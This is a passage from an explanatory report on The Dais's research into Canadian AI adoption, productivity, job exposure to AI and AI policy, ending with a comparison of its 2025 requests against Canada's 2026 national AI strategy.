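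The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy also surveyed 1,306 people for its *Survey on Canadians' Preference for Social Media Age Verification Policies* (2026). Researchers carried out the survey in May 2026, before the government introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate both social media and AI chatbots. Respondents most strongly supported measures that put responsibility on platforms rather than users. Similarly, The Dais found in 2025 that 47 percent of respondents thought platforms should be mainly responsible for fixing harmful content, while 21 percent said government or political leaders and 14 percent said users.

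## What has it found about AI at work, and what has it asked of the national strategy?

Economists at The Dais have found that few Canadian firms used AI before 2024 and that early adopters did not become measurably more productive within two years. They also found that more than half of Canadian workers hold jobs that overlap heavily with what AI can do. In 2025 The Dais used this research to ask the federal government for training, better data, stronger regulators and computing power under Canadian control. The government's 2026 strategy met many of the requests for money and training, but few about oversight.

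### How many businesses use AI?

Lockhart (2023) found in *Automation Nation?* that 3.7 percent of Canadian firms with at least five employees used AI at the end of 2021. He used Statistics Canada's Survey of Digital Technology and Internet Use, which is mandatory and had a 73 percent response rate. An IBM index put the figure at 28 percent for the same year, but large companies dominated its sample.

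About 20 percent of firms with 100 or more employees used AI, compared with about 3 percent of those with 5 to 19. Lockhart's estimates for each size of firm add up to about 2.4 million people, or 15 percent of employees, who worked for a firm that used AI. Many of them would never have used it themselves.

Lockhart also compared 10,355 firms to see how those using AI differed from the rest. Firms that trained their technology staff were 16 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar firms, and he recommended that governments promote training and build demand for AI. But the comparison explained less than 8 percent of the variation between firms, and it can't show whether training leads to AI use or AI use leads to training. In a 2026 Statistics Canada survey, 32 percent of businesses that used AI had trained existing employees because of it.

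Amazon Web Services, which sells AI tools, was one of the study's three funders. The recommendation to build demand for AI suits Amazon, but the adoption figures come from Statistics Canada, not from a funder.

The rate for firms with at least five employees rose to 6.8 percent in 2023. Statistics Canada collected the data between November 2023 and March 2024, about a year after ChatGPT's release.

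The latest official rate is much higher. According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the year before spring 2026. The same survey found rates of 12.2 percent in 2025 and 6.1 percent in 2024. It includes businesses with one to four employees, so its figures do not continue Lockhart's series, but they are comparable with each other and show that the rate tripled in two years. Small firms are also no longer so far behind. In the latest survey, 19.9 percent of firms with one to four employees used AI, compared with 27.8 percent of those with 100 or more.

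Many businesses are still at an early stage of adopting AI, according to the Bank of Canada's *Canadian businesses’ use of AI* (2026). The businesses it surveyed expected AI to affect their investment and employment only gradually.

### Did AI make firms more productive?

To find out whether AI pays off, Vu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Waiting for Takeoff*, studied firms that started using it between early 2020 and late 2021. More than 2,000 firms had answered both the 2019 and the 2021 rounds of the Statistics Canada survey, and the researchers linked the answers to tax records. They then measured each firm's total factor productivity, which is the output it gets beyond what its labour, capital and materials would predict:

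1. They estimated how revenue depends on payroll, assets and the cost of materials in each of 324 industries.
2. They applied these estimates to each firm and treated the revenue that its inputs did not explain as its productivity.
3. They compared the change in productivity growth among firms that adopted AI with the change among firms that did not.

The estimated effect of AI is therefore:

(adopters' growth after − adopters' growth before) − (non-adopters' growth after − non-adopters' growth before)

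This method assumes that, without AI, both groups would have followed the same path.

Firms that adopted AI were 10 to 35 percent more productive than other firms, but they had been ahead before adopting it. In the main model, their productivity grew faster than other firms' in 2020 and more slowly in 2021 and 2022. Five alternative models showed no significant effect on growth. Vu and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of a short-term productivity gain or loss.

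That conclusion is sounder than reading the main model as evidence that AI slowed firms down. The model also showed a significant difference in growth between the groups in 2017, before any of these firms had adopted AI, so their growth probably already followed different trends. The pandemic makes the comparison harder because it affected firms unevenly during the years they were adopting AI.

All of these firms adopted AI before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the results are weak evidence about the chatbots and AI agents businesses use today. Two years may also be too short for gains to appear. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a working paper based on US Census Bureau data, describes manufacturers whose performance fell after they adopted AI and improved later. The Canadian study is good evidence against expecting quick gains from older kinds of AI, but it doesn't rule out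 later ones.

Bardeesy and Côté reviewed or approved the study by Vu and colleagues but did not write it. The Future Skills Centre, a federally funded body that studies training and employment, paid for the study and for most of the later research on jobs.

### Which jobs overlap most with AI?

In *Right Brain, Left Brain, AI Brain*, Li and Dobbs (2025) gave 506 occupations two scores. One, the exposure score, estimates how likely workers are to deal with AI in their daily work. It builds on a method by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, who tracked progress in ten AI applications, such as language modelling and image recognition, and related that progress to occupations.

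The complementarity score estimates whether AI is more likely to assist workers or to replace them in their tasks. Li and Dobbs took this method from researchers at the International Monetary Fund. The score is based on the conditions of a job, including how much responsibility the worker has for other people, how much the work depends on communication, and how serious a mistake would be. Li and Dobbs then split the occupations into four groups by dividing each scale at the middle.

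Lawyers, for example, have high exposure because language models are well suited to researching precedents and drafting standard documents. They also have high complementarity because they are responsible for their clients, argue in court and negotiate settlements, so the method predicts that AI will mostly assist them. Data entry clerks have high exposure too, but their work is routine and structured and their mistakes rarely endanger anyone, so AI is more likely to take over their tasks.

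Because the scale is divided in the middle, about half of all occupations count as highly exposed, however much or little AI can do. The scores can rank jobs, but they don't measure what share of a job AI could take over. The complementarity score also assumes that employers and clients will keep wanting a person to be responsible for important decisions, which is likely in court but less certain in, say, investment management. Li and Dobbs describe their analysis as "directional rather than predictive".

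The Dais has since applied the method to particular sectors:

| Group of occupations | All workers | Federal public servants | Financial sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure, AI more likely to assist | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| High exposure, AI more likely to replace tasks | 29% | 58% | 73% |
| Low exposure, high complementarity | 14% | 11% | 2% |
| Low exposure, low complementarity | 29% | 3% | Under 1% |

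The public service figures come from *Adoption Ready?* (Dobbs, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Côté co-wrote. They are based on the 2021 census, so they describe the jobs people held then, not their use of AI. In that data, 58 percent of public service workers were in jobs where AI is more likely to replace tasks. The Dais later rounded this up to 59 percent and contrasted it with 29 percent of all workers. Counting every highly exposed job, the figures rise to 86 percent of public service workers and 56 percent of all workers.

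Federal departments score so high because they employ many administrators, accountants and auditors. City governments employ more firefighters, police officers and landscapers, and only 31 percent of their workers are in the group most open to task replacement. Dobbs and colleagues recommended that governments start with repetitive, low-risk tasks, publish their AI plans, and work with unions to plan for jobs that change or disappear.

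*Banking on AI* (2026), by Vu and Laghaei, compared the exposure scores for the financial sector with data on how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Answering customers' questions ranked at the 37th percentile of tasks for exposure but at the 97th for use of Claude. Calculating tax information ranked at the 69th percentile for exposure and the 18th for use. These are only two examples, but they suggest that exposure is a poor guide to what people do with AI.

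Vu and Laghaei suggested that the seriousness of mistakes explains the difference, since errors matter more in tax than in answering a routine question. They concluded that generative AI was poorly suited to core numerical work in finance. But analysing financial records ranked high for both the seriousness of mistakes and use of Claude, and the usage data covered all users of the tools, not only those in finance. AI systems have since become much better at calculation, which gives banks another reason not to treat the conclusion as settled.

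In *The Art in Artificial Intelligence*, Vu and Laghaei (2026) studied the creative sector, which employs about 690,000 people and contributes about $65 billion to the economy. They saw possible productivity gains but also significant risks for creative workers. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots?*, Li, Vu and Côté (2026) were more reassuring about schools. All six occupations they studied, which cover about 840,000 jobs, had high exposure to AI and high complementarity with it. Secondary school teachers were the most exposed.

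Hiring data so far show little sign of these effects. Li and Dobbs examined 13 million online job postings from January 2018 to July 2024. Among the jobs most open to task replacement, postings that required no post-secondary education had fallen more than 20 percent below their 2018 level. But in service industries the decline began in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so AI cannot have started it. They found no clear evidence that AI was hollowing out middle-income work.

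### What did The Dais ask for in 2025?

The Dais' *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy* makes 24 requests under the headings of responsible adoption, skills, and sovereignty. It lists no authors and draws on more than 25 of the think tank's reports. The Dais' *Existing Dais AI Work* dates it to 2025.

The Dais argued that lack of knowledge was the main barrier to AI adoption. Most firms without AI said they had no use for it, which The Dais took to mean that their managers did not know enough about it. It asked for programmes aimed at the leaders of such organisations, help for non-profits, and research into which uses of AI raise productivity.

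Some firms are probably right that they have no use for AI, though. In Statistics Canada's 2026 survey, 40 percent of businesses said AI was irrelevant to them, and use was lowest in farming, wholesale trade and construction. Training managers would help only the firms that have overlooked a good use for AI. The research into productive uses should come early because it would help identify those firms.

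The Dais's requests on skills included an AI literacy strategy for all ages, a common framework for schools, and regular data on how AI affects jobs. It also wanted more women in technology, where they have held about one in five jobs for 20 years. And it wanted Canada to narrow the pay gap with the United States, where technology workers earn 46 percent more on average.

Some of these requests would benefit The Dais itself. It wanted the government to expand an AI training programme for non-profits that The Dais helps to run. It also produces digital literacy material for schools, and it wanted Statistics Canada to work with think tanks on labour market data. The submission mentions the training programme and the school material, but the proposals still come from a possible recipient of the money.

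### From one AI law to existing regulators

Two years after its submission on AIDA, The Dais no longer asked for a dedicated AI law. It wanted existing regulators to work out how their powers apply to AI and where the gaps are. It also wanted new privacy and online safety laws to deal with deepfakes, disinformation and risks to children.

The government had already signalled that it would not make a new version of AIDA a priority. The Dais also argued that because AI affects health, finance, national security and many other fields, it was "unrealistic" to expect one commissioner, agency or law to manage everything. It said existing bodies could act sooner than a new one, and that the United Kingdom's 2023 framework offered a model.

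This was a sensible response to the politics, but Tessono had told INDU that existing regulators' powers were too weak. The submission partly addresses this by asking for more money and new legal powers for bodies such as the Privacy Commissioner. It does not say who would deal with a biased hiring system if the problem were neither a privacy breach nor harmful online content. Human rights bodies might, and the submission includes them in its plan for regulators to work together, but AIDA would have put duties on the company before anyone complained.

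The Dais also repeated Andrey's argument that clear rules would encourage firms to adopt AI, and the evidence for it has improved since he testified. In 2026, 13.4 percent of businesses, and 30 percent of those with 100 or more employees, told Statistics Canada that cybersecurity or privacy concerns limited their use of AI. These concerns were the most common barrier among businesses overall. Clear rules might reassure some of these businesses, but others may be worried about hackers.

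### Sovereignty and computing power

AI sovereignty means a country's control over the computing, data and AI systems it depends on. The Dais wanted the government to define the term formally, because companies and officials could otherwise use it for very different things. It pointed out that OpenAI, an American company, had offered to help build Canada's "sovereign" AI.

The concern grew after the United States published its AI Action Plan in summer 2025. The plan aimed to make the United States technologically dominant and to export a complete set of American hardware, models and software to allies. The Dais saw this as a threat to Canada's economic security, since Canadian organisations already relied on American cloud companies. It also cited its earlier study, *Can Canada Compute?*, which found that Canada had less publicly owned computing power than any other G7 country.

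The Dais did not want Canada to build everything itself. It advised against competing in the design and manufacture of advanced chips, and distinguished between two needs:

- **Strategic computing:** Systems for uses such as defence and energy security should run on computers that Canadians own and operate.
- **General access:** Companies that want to develop or sell AI products need affordable computing power, but not all of it has to meet the same standard of national control.

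Canada could get the strategic capacity by buying from Canadian cloud companies, sharing facilities with allies such as the European Union and Japan, or expanding its own supercomputers. The Dais also wanted a "grand challenge" programme to identify where Canada most needs AI of its own, with public and private money for companies that could supply it.

The best part of the proposal is that it separates the two needs, which limits the most expensive form of independence to the systems that require it. But even with Canadian ownership, Canada would still depend on foreign chips, and a supplier's government could restrict their export.

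### How does the government's strategy compare?

The Government of Canada published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, subtitled *AI for All*, in June 2026. The table compares the strategy and two bills introduced the same year with The Dais's main requests. "Met" means the government has made a matching commitment, whether or not it has delivered. A match does not show that The Dais caused the decision.

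| Request | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Help organisations that use little AI | $500 million for regional AI programmes, $500 million in financing for smaller firms, and an online tool to assess readiness | Met |
| Targeted money for non-profits | Included in wider programmes, but no dedicated fund | Partly met |
| Better data on adoption and jobs | A Statistics Canada programme to measure AI's use and effects | Met |
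| Have regulators review their powers over AI | No such commitment | Not met |
| Privacy and online safety laws | Bill C-36 on privacy and Bill C-34 on social media and chatbots | Partly met |
| Citizens' assemblies or similar bodies | Support for public participation in principle, but no permanent body | Not met |
| AI literacy for all ages | A National AI Literacy Initiative with entry-level training for everyone | Met |
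| A common AI framework for schools | Training for more than 3,000 teachers, but no framework | Partly met |
| A formal definition of AI sovereignty | A description of Canadian control, but no formal definition | Not met |
| Sovereign computing for the highest priorities | A public supercomputer, secure government systems and large data centres, without a list of priority uses | Partly met |
| A grand challenge programme | AI "missions", starting with $200 million for health | Partly met |
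| Computing power for Canadian companies | $700 million more for the Compute Access Fund | Met |

The request on privacy and online safety is only partly met because a bill has no legal force until Parliament passes it. The health mission partly matches what The Dais asked for because it aims to improve services, while The Dais wanted to find areas where Canada has no good alternative to foreign AI.

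The weakest area is oversight. The government promised $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a certification scheme for trustworthy products, and work on watermarks for AI-generated content. These could give people better information about AI, but none would force a company to fix a harmful system. Without a review of regulators' powers, the government may not find out which harms the two bills don't cover until someone has suffered them.

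Public participation also remains limited. According to The Dais, critics called the 2025 consultation unrepresentative, rushed and too favourable to industry. The government answered in the strategy that it had received more than 11,000 submissions and advice from a 28-member task force. The consultation was large, but it did not give the public the continuing role The Dais had requested.

The government's computing plans were larger than The Dais's but less selective. Its planned data centres would serve "a broad spectrum of Canadian clients", with 850 megawatts of capacity proposed by 2030. The government also said Canada would build, share or buy technology depending on the case. This approach is reasonable, but without a definition of sovereignty, it is hard to judge when buying from a foreign company is acceptable.

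The government's main target is for 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from the 12 percent it gave as the current rate. The target may be easier to reach than it looks, because the rate is already 19.2 percent and would have to rise by about 5 percentage points a year, less than the 7-point increase of the past year. A business also counts toward the target whether or not it gains anything from AI, although The Dais had warned against "adoption at any cost" and Vu and colleagues had found no quick gain among earlier adopters. The government expects AI to add 3 percent to Canada's economic output through higher labour productivity, and measuring that gain would test the strategy better than counting users.
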